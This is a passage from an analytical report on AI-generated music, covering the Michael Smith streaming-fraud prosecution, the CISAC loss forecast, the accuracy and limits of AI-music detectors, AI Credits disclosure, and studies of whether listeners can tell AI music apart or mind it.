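Fraud could be more or less common on Spotify than on Deezer. A larger service offers fraudsters more money and more ordinary traffic to hide in, but it can also spend more on catching them. The companies' definitions may also differ. "Engagement" may include more than streams, and Duboff referred to tracks that "appear" to be primarily prompt-generated, which may not be the same tracks that Deezer's software would flag.

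One piece of evidence comes from other services. Wendel reported that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This is compatible with a share of 1 to 3 percent, because someone with 500 saved songs is counted even if only one of them, or 0.2 percent, is AI-generated. AI music reaches a lot of people, but it may take up very little of their listening.

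### The case against Michael Smith

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, collected royalties from 2017 to 2024 for streams generated by bots. His prosecution was the first criminal case in the United States over streaming fraud involving AI-generated songs.

Smith started with bots. Prosecutors said in their 2024 indictment that in October 2017 he emailed himself an estimate of his income. He had 52 cloud accounts that each ran 20 bots, for a total of 1,040. Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent per play, he expected to make $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

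Michael Smith didn't have enough music to hide the number of plays from his bots, and a distributor flagged his streams as abuse in March 2018, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). That October, the distributor warned him that it would pull his releases, and he called the accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy."

According to the indictment, Smith wrote that year that he needed to "get a TON of songs fast" to get around the services' anti-fraud policies. The head of an AI music company began supplying him with thousands of tracks a week in return for a share of the money. Smith gave the tracks invented artist names such as Calm Baseball. Spread across 100,000 tracks, his 661,440 daily plays would come to fewer than seven per track.

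Compton (2026) reported in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* that one man eventually had hundreds of thousands of AI songs and up to 10,000 bot accounts playing them at a time. The bots played the songs billions of times on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. He lied to the services when they noticed signs of fraud and asked him about them.

Prosecutors charged him in September 2024 with wire fraud and money laundering, according to CMU, a music business news service. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to five years in prison, as Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reported. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. The original charges alleged that he took more than $10 million, which probably explains the larger sum in Help Net Security's headline, *Fake AI songs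 streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*.

Prosecutors asked for Smith to serve nearly four years in prison. On 6 October 2026, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The judge called the fraud "extremely serious" and stressed how long it had lasted. Smith wept in court and said he hoped to repay the money by working in audio production after his release.

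*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reported that Smith's lawyers had argued he should avoid prison partly because the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters. Prosecutors and industry groups disputed this. The lawyers have a point about individual musicians. Smith took a little over $1 million a year. Even if all of it had come out of Spotify's 2024 payouts of $10 billion, it would have been about 0.01 percent of the total, and a band earning $2,000 would have lost about 20 cents.

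Smith took a small share of the royalty pool, but that doesn't excuse the theft. A thief who takes a cent from every bank account in a country still steals a fortune. Other people run the same scheme, and if a hundred did what Smith did, the pool would lose about 1 percent. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people commit this kind of fraud because of a "perceived lack of a legal risk."

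Spotify said after the charges that only about $60,000 of the alleged $10 million had come from its service. If that is right, fraud losses can vary widely between services, which is another reason not to apply Deezer's percentages to all of them.

Smith's case also shows that streaming fraud doesn't need good music. He began years before Suno could produce a convincing song, and the quality of his tracks didn't matter because only bots were listening. Better generators have made tracks cheaper to produce, but how good the songs sound matters much more to musicians who compete for human listeners than to fraudsters.

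### Competition for real listeners

The roughly 15 percent of AI streams that Deezer doesn't exclude make up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams on the service. This is a rough upper limit on how much people there choose to listen to AI music. The true share is probably lower, because some of those streams must come from bots that Deezer missed.

That is a small loss for musicians as a whole, but it may not fall on them evenly. Plays added by a bot cut every rights holder's income by the same tiny percentage, but when a listener chooses an AI song over a human musician's, that musician bears the whole loss.

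Suppose a pianist who records quiet music for studying also has 500,000 streams a month and earns $2,000. If listeners switch a tenth of those plays to generated piano music, total streams stay the same and nobody else loses anything, but she loses $200, more than twenty times what the band lost in the worst 2026 case that excludes fraud.

Average figures can therefore hide serious harm in one kind of music. If a style accounts for 2 percent of listening and the whole 0.45 percent went to AI tracks in that style, those tracks would have more than a fifth of its listening. Deezer's totals don't break AI streams down by genre, so they can't show whether streams are concentrated this way. This seems most plausible for sleep music and other background sounds, where people often don't know or care who is playing.

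Some listening to AI songs also adds to total listening instead of replacing other music. A man who generates a birthday song for his daughter and plays it on Spotify for a week might otherwise have played nothing. Under the royalty formula, his plays still slightly reduce other artists' shares of the pool, but they don't take a listener from any particular musician. Only a study of what people played before and after they found an AI artist could separate the two effects, and streaming services are best placed to do one.

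### Background music and lost commissions

Human musicians faced competition from cheap music long before Suno. "The Ghosts in the Machine," an article by the journalist Liz Pelly in the January 2025 issue of Harper's, described a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies supplied tracks for playlists of calm or background music on terms cheaper for Spotify. The musicians were real, but they typically recorded under invented names for a flat fee and gave up some or all of the royalties. Spotify has said since 2017 that it has never created fake artists, but this does not rule out buying cheap music from companies that invent names.

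Musicians who lost playlist places to these stock tracks already had reason to complain, and AI might not make their position much worse. If a generated track replaces a stock track on a sleep playlist, a pianist who lost her place years earlier still earns the same. The session player who used to get a few hundred dollars for recording the stock track loses income instead. That player may have no royalties at stake, so the loss won't appear in any count of streams.

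The same is true of music for adverts, podcasts and corporate videos. Suppose a producer used to pay a composer $400 for two minutes of cheerful guitar and now gets something adequate from a generator that costs $30 a month. The track may never go on Spotify or Deezer, but losing that one job costs the composer more than the band loses in a year at $9 a month, about $110.

By Holzmüller's figures, almost 99 percent of the songs that Suno's users generate never reach a streaming service. Most of these are probably jokes or experiments that no composer would have been paid to write. But if even one in a thousand of the 7 million songs made each day replaced a paid job, musicians would lose 7,000 jobs a day.

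There is very little evidence about how many commissions composers have lost. Some musicians in the Water & Music study reported saving money on session players, which suggests that some paid work is disappearing, but the study didn't cover advertisers or video producers, or measure how much money was involved. The financial records of companies that license background music would be more useful, particularly what they paid composers each year before and after AI music generators became good.

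### The CISAC forecast

The best-known estimate of musicians' losses is a forecast published in December 2024 by CISAC, an international confederation of collecting societies. The consultancy PMP Strategy, which carried out the study, estimated that about 24 percent of music creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028. That was about €4 billion a year, which implies that creators would earn roughly €17 billion without AI. "Creators" here means mainly songwriters and composers, because CISAC's members collect their royalties.

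The study described two ways for creators to lose money. AI companies would use their work without paying, and AI music would replace their music. Only the second reduces what a songwriter earns today, because unpaid licence fees are income she has never received, though she may well deserve it.

The forecast assumed that AI music would grow very quickly and that by 2028 it would take about 20 percent of revenue at ordinary streaming services and about 60 percent at music libraries, which license ready-made tracks for films and adverts. It also assumed that AI companies would broadly continue as they were in 2024, using music without permission or payment.

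The 20 percent forecast for streaming looks much too high so far. AI supplies nearly half of the new tracks on Deezer, but its payable streams are at most about 0.45 percent of the total. If that share tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach about 4 percent in late 2028. It would have to grow more than fortyfold to reach 20 percent.

Deezer took part in the study and still cites it. In the same October 2026 release that puts AI at 1 to 3 percent of streams, Deezer calls the forecast loss a "colossal, even critical, challenge" for music creation. Deezer also licenses its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if the industry takes the threat seriously. CISAC's members also have an interest in a large estimate, because they would collect the fees if AI companies had to pay.

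Steps that companies have taken since the forecast may explain part of the gap. Deezer stopped recommending AI tracks, Tidal stopped paying for them, and Suno and Udio signed licences with some record companies. A forecast hasn't necessarily failed if it led people to prevent what it described. But AI tracks had only 0.5 percent of Deezer's streams in September 2025, before Tidal stopped paying for them and before most of the licences were signed, so those measures can't explain why the share was low to begin with.

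Growth in musicians' total income wouldn't refute CISAC's forecast, which compares 2028 with a world without AI music. Songwriters could earn more in 2028 than in 2024 and still receive €4 billion less than they would have without AI music. Nobody can observe that other world, so the figure will be hard to check even after 2028.

The forecast for music libraries may prove more accurate. A library track usually only has to suit a scene and be cheap, and the person choosing it isn't a fan of whoever recorded it. Listeners' loyalty to particular singers probably explains much of AI's poor performance on streaming services, but it would give library composers almost no protection.

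## Whether AI music can be detected and labelled reliably

Deezer's estimate that AI tracks get 1 to 3 percent of its streams depends on how accurately its software identifies those tracks. Most of the proposed rules for AI music also depend on accurate detection. Tidal has to identify a wholly AI-generated recording before it can remove it, and collecting the charge Holzmüller wants would require knowing which songs came from a generator. A service would not need detection only if it accepted all music and treated it the same way.

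Court rulings could make detection more important. In TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, said that one reason for building a detector was that generators trained on unlicensed music might turn out to be unlawful. Deezer might then have to remove everything a particular model had made before a certain date. To do that, it would need to know whether AI made a track, which generator made it, and roughly when.

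### The traces a generator leaves

Most music generators have two parts. The first works out how the music should continue, using a compressed code much shorter than the audio. The second, the decoder, turns that code into sound. Deezer's detectors use marks left by the decoder rather than the tune.

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) ran each of 25,000 recordings from the Free Music Archive, an online library, through nine versions of several decoders. Every copy had the same notes and singers as its original, so a detector couldn't rely on differences in genre, for example. The best detector still classified 99.8 percent of the test recordings correctly.

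*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), also from Deezer, explains why this works. A decoder expands a short code into a long recording, usually in several steps. In a common design, each step inserts zeros between the values it receives and then smooths the result.

Suppose one step receives 2,000 values a second and has to produce 16,000. It puts seven zeros after each value, so the original values now arrive like the ticks of a very fast clock, 2,000 times a second. Regular ticking produces a tone at 2,000 hertz and more tones at multiples of it, here 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. In general, a step that receives f values a second and expands them k times leaves peaks at

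frequency = n × f, where n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to k ÷ 2

The smoothing should remove these peaks, but it normally covers too few values at a time to remove them all. Later steps copy the peaks again, so the finished recording contains a row of evenly spaced peaks, mostly hidden under the music.

The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, note that the same design produced peaks in identical places after training on different music collections. Retraining a generator on licensed songs would therefore leave its traces unchanged, but redesigning its decoder might change them.

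Because the traces are so regular, a detector can be very simple. Deezer's method averages the strength of each frequency over the whole track, subtracts the smooth curve that ordinary music has, and checks the peaks that remain. It has about 4,000 parameters, whereas some neural networks that do the same job have tens of millions, so it needs little enough computing power to run on every upload.

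This kind of detector recognises a decoder, which is different from recognising AI music. The "AI" examples in the 2025 experiment were copies of human songs. When a band performs a song written by software, the recording has no decoder marks. Some tools that musicians use on their own recordings also have similar expanding steps. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, say that stem separators probably leave marks of their own, although these didn't seem to affect their results. Stem separation is the most common use of AI in two surveys of musicians, so a detector that mistook it for AI generation would wrongly accuse many people.

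The music itself also contains clues. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) found generated piano passages with more than ten notes at once, wind parts with no time for the player to breathe, and singing that sounded like words but wasn't. These clues are easier to explain to a musician than a comb of peaks. But a person programming a piano part on a computer can also write eleven notes at once, so such clues are weak evidence by themselves.

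### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar music

Liu and colleagues assembled 361,166 tracks, including human recordings and the output of ten generators, among them Suno and Udio. They trained nine detectors on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. Five scored at least 99.5 percent.

They then ran two harder tests. They retrained the detectors with one generator left out and tested them on that generator's music. They also tried the original detectors on 8,672 recordings uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, long before Suno existed. The table gives error rates for five of the detectors.

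| Detector | AI tracks missed, known generators | AI tracks missed, worst unseen generator | Human tracks flagged, familiar source | Human tracks flagged, unfamiliar source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| AST | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2% | 40.1% | 0.2% | 56.5% |
| M5 | 1.4% | 96.0% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Deezer's published method | 2.8% | 97.3% | 2.0% | 5.6% |

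ResNet18+Spec made almost no mistakes on music similar to its training data and performed very well on music from new generators, but it labelled nearly three-quarters of the old human recordings as AI. The human music in its training set came from YouTube and Jamendo, a site for independent musicians, and the model had probably learned to classify anything that differed from those recordings as AI. A company that tested it only on familiar music would not have found this problem.

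Deezer's method errs in the opposite direction. It looks for particular traces and labels a track human if it finds none, so it wrongly flags fewer human tracks but can miss nearly everything from an unfamiliar decoder. Afchar and colleagues found the same weakness in 2025, when detectors trained on one family of decoders scored close to zero on others. Deezer's kind of error is better for a service that deletes whatever it flags, because a missed AI song does very little harm to other musicians.

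Two commercial detectors did worse on a smaller sample. Ircam Amplify missed 29 percent of AI tracks and flagged 9 percent of human ones as AI. Resemble AI, whose main business is detecting fake speech, flagged 71 percent of the human tracks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the companies had trained their products on other data, but a distributor that buys a detector will also use it on music that wasn't in its training data.

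The importance of training data is even clearer in *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026), which tested four detectors that anyone can download. One was SpecTTTra, which had scored 99.5 percent after Liu and colleagues trained it on their own collection. The published version caught only 9 percent of the AI tracks in Oh's test. A detector that Oh had built scored highest, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

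Oh also tested a public version of Deezer's method. It caught 97 percent of one set of Suno tracks and 88 percent of a set from Udio. It wrongly flagged 2 percent of human recordings from the Free Music Archive, but 21 percent of human recordings from the web that Oh had chosen to be difficult. The 21 percent is a rough figure because the difficult set had only 73 tracks before Oh divided it up for testing. Deezer runs a different version on its own service, and that version may do better.

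### Altered recordings

Ordinary changes to a recording, such as saving it in a smaller file or fitting it to a video, can disturb the traces that detectors rely on. When Afchar and colleagues tested eight common alterations, their detector's accuracy fell from 99.8 percent to between 58 and 98 percent. Nearly all the new errors were AI tracks misclassified as human. Further training on the altered recordings restored high accuracy, but the researchers warned that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method" and recommended updating detectors regularly, like antivirus software.

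Dugelay and colleagues have since designed a detector that recognises the pattern of peaks even after one common type of alteration has moved it, and that estimates how much the track has been altered. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) trains and tests detectors on edited human recordings, which they could wrongly flag as AI-generated.

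*Beyond Artifacts* (2026) describes a detector that analyses vocals, audio effects and musical structure instead of decoder traces. It might still work if the decoder changes, but the paper acknowledges that any detector built on fixed assumptions may become outdated as generators improve. Services will therefore probably have to keep paying for new detectors as long as companies release new generators.

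### Songs that are partly AI

Detectors have the most trouble with songs that mix human and AI parts, which are also the songs musicians disagree about most. Rigaud and colleagues took 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals and backing, and ran one or the other through a decoder to imitate AI generation. They then tested the mixed songs on a detector trained only to tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones.

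With both parts at their original volume, the detector labelled as fully generated 99 percent of the songs with real vocals and an AI backing, and 55 percent of those with AI vocals and a real backing. This is probably because drums and other backing instruments fill the high frequencies the detector analyses, while a singer is often silent.

The songwriter in Jeddah who sings her own words over a generated band would therefore almost always get the same label as somebody who typed a one-line prompt. If Tidal's software works similarly, it could remove her song under a rule meant to spare AI-assisted tracks. A famous singer's cloned voice over a real band would go undetected almost half the time, though that is arguably the case musicians most want to catch.

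Rigaud and colleagues tried separating the vocals from the backing and testing each part, but the separation spread the traces from one part to the other. When only the backing was AI, the detector wrongly flagged the real vocals 95 percent of the time. They had more success testing short pieces of the whole mix and estimating how loud each part was in each piece. If the traces disappear whenever the singer pauses, for instance, they probably come from the voice. This method still sometimes mistook real vocals over an AI backing for AI vocals.

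The detector Deezer uses can't yet tell which parts of a song are AI-generated. It measures how strong the traces of AI are, and Deezer flags an album when they are strong enough. It can't tell whether a voice or a guitar left the traces, or who wrote the lyrics. "We can't really say that we only detect fully AI-generated songs," Moussallam told TechRadar. Deezer's counts of "fully AI-generated" uploads therefore probably include some songs with a human singer.

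The accuracy of an AI label can't be measured until its meaning is defined, and researchers disagree on how a detector should classify songs that mix human and AI-generated music. Liu and colleagues had a generator remix human recordings and counted it as an error when a detector failed to flag the result. Rigaud and colleagues counted it as an error when a detector flagged a mixed song as fully generated. A detector that flags every song containing any AI would do very well in the first test and badly in the second.

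### What a 1 percent error rate does

Suppose a service receives 100,000 tracks a day, of which 56,000 are human-made, the proportion Deezer reported in April 2026. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human tracks, it mislabels 560 a day, or about 204,000 a year. Deezer's published method had a false-positive rate of 5.6 percent on unfamiliar music, which would mean about 3,100 mislabelled tracks a day.

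Most of the flags would still be correct, because so many new uploads are AI. That changes if the service scans its old catalogue, where AI tracks are much rarer. The table is for a detector that catches 95 percent of AI tracks and a catalogue of 100 million tracks, 2 percent of which are AI.

| | One day's uploads | Old catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human tracks | 56,000 | 98 million |
| AI tracks | 44,000 | 2 million |
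| Human tracks flagged by mistake | 560 | 980,000 |
| AI tracks flagged | 41,800 | 1.9 million |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 1.3% | 34% |

Of the flags the same software raises, one in 76 is wrong for new uploads and about one in three is wrong for the old catalogue. A service could reasonably label new music automatically but have a person check anything from before 2023 or so.

The mistakes also won't fall evenly on musicians. If they were random, someone with 12 songs would have about an 11 percent chance of at least one false flag. But if something about how a musician records triggers a false flag on one song, it will probably do so on all 12. Fewer musicians would then be wrongly flagged, but those who are could lose their whole catalogue at once. Oh's results support this, since the rate of false flags depended heavily on where the human music came from.

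A company can reduce false flags by requiring stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then miss more AI tracks. The right threshold depends on the penalty. One wrong flag in a hundred may be acceptable if a flag only prompts a human review, but that rate is much too high if the musician loses her royalties.

### Spotify's combination of signals

Spotify combines outside detection tools with listeners' behaviour, upload patterns and metadata to decide what to leave out of its recommendations. The company said in October 2026, in a passage Stereogum quoted, that "no single signal catches slop or spam on its own" and that AI detection "will only get harder as generative AI evolves."

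Flagging a track only when two checks agree can greatly reduce false alarms, but it lets more spam through. Suppose an audio detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human tracks and a check for suspicious upload patterns wrongly flags 5 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.05 percent of human tracks will fail both checks, which is 28 a day instead of 560 with the audio detector alone. If the checks separately catch 95 and 60 percent of AI spam, requiring both catches only 57 percent.

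In practice the mistakes are likely to be related. An electronic musician who works alone at home may make unusually synthetic music and release a track every week, so she could fail both checks for innocent reasons. Two outside detectors that look for the same decoder traces may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

Spotify's method also detects something different from Deezer's. Skipped songs and mass uploads are evidence of slop or spam, but very weak evidence of how someone made a track. A spokesperson quoted by MyJoyOnline said Spotify's priority is harmful uses of AI, and the combination of signals seems sensible for that purpose. It couldn't support a reliable "AI" label, because a generated song that people enjoy and that was uploaded only once would look normal on every signal except the audio.

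### Wrongly accused musicians

Such mistakes are already affecting people, including the human artists DistroKid removed in its recent clean-up. When SubmitHub asked artists about flagged releases, 31 percent denied using AI tools, but an honest musician will find that very hard to prove.

Afchar and colleagues compare this to the situation of students whose teachers use software to check essays for AI. Some students have struggled to clear themselves because the software's workings are secret and the teacher trusts it. A musician can offer early demos or project files from her recording software as evidence, if she kept them and someone agrees to review them.

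Dugelay and colleagues argue that a detector should be interpretable so that people have some recourse after a false alarm. A large neural network may output only a score, but Deezer's method can show which peaks it found, and an engineer could then check whether a studio tool might have produced them.

Artists on Spotify can see an AI Persona badge on their own profile and appeal against it. But unless Spotify tells a musician that her songs have dropped out of recommendations, she may notice only that fewer people are playing her music, which could happen for many other reasons.

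### AI Credits and the DDEX standard

Musicians can also disclose their use of AI themselves. DDEX, an organisation that sets standards for the data music companies exchange, has been developing a common way to credit the use of AI, with help from Spotify and distributors including DistroKid, CD Baby and Believe. The aim is for listeners to see the same information whichever service they use.

Spotify launched its own version, AI Credits, as a beta on 16 April 2026. Artists tell their label or distributor how they used AI, and Spotify shows this in the song's credits on its mobile app. A credit can specify what AI contributed to, such as the vocals, lyrics or production. The songwriter in Jeddah could disclose that AI generated her band without suggesting that it also wrote her lyrics.

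No current audio detector gives as much detail as credits can, and AI-written lyrics leave no decoder traces when a person sings them. Credits are therefore much better than detection for honest musicians. They also avoid false alarms, because nobody has to guess whether AI was used.

But a missing AI credit doesn't show whether the artist used AI. The artist may have used none, may have a distributor that doesn't offer the option yet, may not have heard of it, or may be hiding something. Listeners would most like to know about the people who hide their use of AI. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* looked at dozens of suspicious tracks on Spotify and didn't find a credit on any of them.

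Spotify says it receives tens of thousands of AI credits a day, while reports put uploads at about 100,000 a day. One song can have separate credits for vocals, lyrics and production, so 30,000 credits might cover 30,000 songs or only 10,000. Without the number of songs, it is hard to say what share of AI music people are disclosing.

Houghton writes that other services, Apple Music and Amazon Music, ask more of distributors, requiring both strict metadata tags and legal proof of consent for the training data. If they strictly enforced the consent requirement, a musician who made a string part in an older version of Suno could hardly meet it, since Suno admits it trained on recordings without permission. Such requirements may also tempt people to hide their use of AI.

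Detection and disclosure would probably work better together. A service could compare a track's credits with its detector's result and ask the artist about any strong disagreement before applying a label. The artist would then have a chance to explain, and could hide the use of AI only by lying in answer to a direct question.

According to 404 Media, Suno and Udio both put inaudible watermarks in the music they generate, which in theory would make it easy for Spotify to tag those tracks. Checking for watermarks should cause very few false alarms, because human recordings wouldn't normally contain one. But it can't identify music from generators that don't add them, and Afchar and colleagues call the technique "far from flawless." In a song that mixes human and AI parts, a watermark in the strings also wouldn't show whether the singer was human.

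### SoullessMusic and SlopTracker

In May 2026 GQ published an interview with Slime Dot, supposedly a young R&B artist from Las Vegas, who denied being AI. The magazine said it was debunking the rumours, but later added a note that Slime Dot was an AI avatar. Two volunteer websites were more accurate. SoullessMusic, a database of AI artists on Spotify, lists Slime Dot as "almost certainly AI," and SlopTracker, which checks songs that users upload or link to, rated one Slime Dot track 95 percent likely to come from Suno.

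Graeme Fulton started SoullessMusic after seeing musicians complain on Instagram that AI artists had copied their songs. Users submit tracks they suspect are AI-generated. The site runs them through open-source detectors, searches their metadata for signs of a particular generator, and checks whether the artist has a Wikipedia article and how quickly the artist releases music. Fulton reviews each case himself before adding it to the database. Spotify also combines several signals, on a larger scale, but SoullessMusic publishes its results as a list.

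One of the site's sources is SONICS, the project that produced SpecTTTra. In Oh's test, the published version of SpecTTTra missed most AI tracks but flagged only about 4 percent of human ones, so the greater risk may be that SoullessMusic overlooks AI artists. Checking Wikipedia is less fair to beginners, because most new musicians don't have an article.

Figures like SlopTracker's 95 percent are also easy to misread. Afchar and colleagues warn that a detector's score isn't a "percentage of AI content." A score of 95 percent doesn't necessarily mean that 95 out of 100 tracks with that score are AI, either. That would be true only if someone had checked the scores against many tracks of known origin, and a new generator could still change the result.

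SoullessMusic estimates from public streaming figures that the AI artists in its database earn $5.7 million a year on Spotify. Any human musician listed by mistake would inflate that total and be misrepresented to fans as AI. Fulton told 404 Media that false positives are "not ideal" but will happen, because it is "still quite tricky to check what's AI and what's not."

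## Whether listeners can tell and whether they mind

Fulton finds some AI artists hard to identify even with detection software, which someone listening in the car doesn't have. A listener who can't tell that AI made a song may still enjoy it less once she finds out, and she may keep playing it anyway. Evidence about whether listeners can tell, how much they enjoy a song, or whether they keep playing it is often weak evidence about the other two.

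### Three songs and 9,000 listeners

In November 2025 Deezer announced that 97 percent of people couldn't tell fully AI-generated music from human music. The polling company Ipsos had surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Respondents listened to three tracks and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. Wendel reported that two were. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

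Deezer didn't explain what counted as failing. It probably meant getting at least one of the three tracks wrong, so a listener who got two right would still fail. By that standard, someone who tossed a coin for each track would fail 87.5 percent of the time, because they would get all three right only one time in eight.

On that reading, a 97 percent failure rate is worse than guessing, possibly because people assume music is human unless something sounds wrong. Someone who answered "human" four times out of five, whatever was playing, would get all three right 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2 percent of the time, very close to the 3 percent Ipsos found. The result may therefore reflect listeners' expectations as much as their ability to hear a difference.

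With 9,000 people, Ipsos could measure very precisely how well the public judges these three recordings, but three other recordings might have given a very different figure.

Listeners' ability to tell AI music from human music can vary widely from piece to piece. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) played about 50 people two pairs of unlabeled instrumental pieces. In each pair, Suno had generated one piece and a human producer had composed the other from the same instructions. For the upbeat pair, 57 percent of listeners identified both pieces correctly. For the calm pair, only 14 percent did, and four out of five thought the human piece was AI.

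### Tests with more songs

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) used about 30 songs, including Suno tracks that people had posted on Reddit. They paired these with recordings that independent musicians made before Suno existed, and analysed the answers of 308 listeners, who each judged four pairs.

When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners who identified one as AI were right 53 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66 percent of the time, or 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. Similar songs are probably easier to judge because fewer differences distract the listener. Someone comparing a metal song with a pop song may not know whether an odd-sounding voice comes from the genre or the software.

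Those figures exclude the 43 percent of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they didn't know, although every pair contained exactly one AI song. Counting those answers, listeners identified the AI song only about a third of the time.

People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music generators. But musical training isn't always enough. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) tested 71 musically trained listeners on 18 melodic excerpts and found only a very small link between who had composed a melody and who the listeners thought had.

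The Suno songs in the Reddit experiment date from February 2025 or earlier, and Suno released a model with better vocals that September. People might find newer songs harder to recognize as AI, though they have also had more time to learn what AI music sounds like.

People may respond differently to AI and human music even when they can't tell which is which. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 listener studies. In one, 101 people had difficulty telling AI-generated Japanese pop from human pop but still rated the human songs as more emotionally intense. The study compared different songs, however, so the human ones may simply have been better.

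### The same music with a different label

Researchers can test whether knowing about AI changes people's enjoyment of music by playing everyone the same recording and varying only what they tell listeners about it. If people then rate it differently, the quality of the music can't be the reason.

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) tested how what listeners are told about a track's origin affects how much they like it, using 178 people and 76 AI-generated tracks. The researchers told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. Average liking was 2.88 out of 5 with the AI label and 3.18 with the soundtrack label. A third group, which had to guess who composed each track, gave an average rating of 2.87.

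Besides implying a human composer, the soundtrack label may have led people to imagine a film, which might have made them enjoy the piece more. When the researchers allowed for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI, the gap shrank to 0.21 and they could no longer rule out chance. The choice of generator made a bigger difference, with Suno's tracks scoring 0.59 higher than those from a rival, Stable Audio.

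Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026), in *Moral echoes*, avoided the soundtrack problem by describing the creator of each song as either a human musician or an AI model. They played three songs in Norwegian to 400 British and American listeners who didn't speak the language. When the description was neutral, people liked the songs about 4 points less on a 100-point scale if they thought AI had made them, but this difference could be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly range from a 10-point drop to a 2-point rise, so the experiment doesn't show that the label makes no difference.

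The same listeners reacted more clearly to descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a musician abusing aspiring artists, which lowered liking by about 8 points. The researchers found no sign that bad behaviour mattered less when they attributed it to an AI model. Musicians who object to unlicensed training might persuade more listeners by explaining how a company got its training data than by pointing out that a song is AI, but this is a guess because the experiment wasn't about training.

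Genre may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. In *AI composer bias*, Shank and colleagues (2023) found that telling people AI had composed electronic music didn't change how much they liked it, but He and Sun report that the same team did find a drop in liking for classical music. Listeners may mind AI less in electronic music because they already expect machines there.

In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) report that disclosing the use of AI did not lower ratings in an experiment with electronic dance music. Another experiment had 1,248 participants, according to their working paper *When Music is Made by AI*, who heard either pop or dance songs. They were more inclined to replay the AI songs than the human ones, but disclosure reduced both that inclination and the amount they would pay, mainly among pop listeners.

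In a small experiment by He and Sun, however, 64 people heard eight AI-generated pop songs with randomly assigned labels. They reported more positive emotion when a song was labeled as AI, and most of their other ratings did not differ. The listeners were university students in Singapore, according to PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias*, and may be unusually comfortable with the technology.

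The size of the effect also depends on what researchers measure. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri asked people which of two pieces they preferred. With correct labels, 41 percent chose the calm AI piece. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the AI piece was labeled human, 72 percent chose it. A slight bias is enough to change someone's choice between two pieces she likes almost equally, so this shift may not reflect a stronger bias than the difference of a third of a point out of 5.

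### Enjoying a song and wanting to hear it again

*Liking Without Endorsing* (Edelblum and Poe, 2026) found that people expected to enjoy AI music less than human music, but the gap narrowed once they listened. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports that 88 percent of consumers said they preferred human-made music in the abstract, but that within 60 seconds of hearing a song, they rated it as highly with an AI label as with a human one.

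Yet listeners remained 15 to 25 percent less willing to replay the song, explore the artist or share it. "They like it, they just don't want to be seen liking it," Poe said. Embarrassment could explain why people are less willing to share the song, but it is a weaker explanation for why they are less willing to replay it, which they can do alone. Some may enjoy the song but object to AI music on principle.

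Other effects don't appear in ratings of enjoyment. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, played instrumental pieces to 300 people and asked whether they had imagined a story while listening. Listeners reported imagining one for 57 percent of the pieces labeled as human-composed and 50 percent of those labeled as AI-composed. The label had this effect whether a human or AI had composed the piece. One possible reason is that people look for meaning when they think somebody was trying to tell them something.

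### Luminate's survey of interest in AI music

Luminate, which supplies the data for Billboard's charts, asked Americans aged 13 and over who had heard of generative AI whether knowing that AI had helped to produce music would make them more or less interested in listening to it. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) reports that those who would be less interested outnumbered those who would be more interested by 13 percentage points in May 2025 and by 20 in November.

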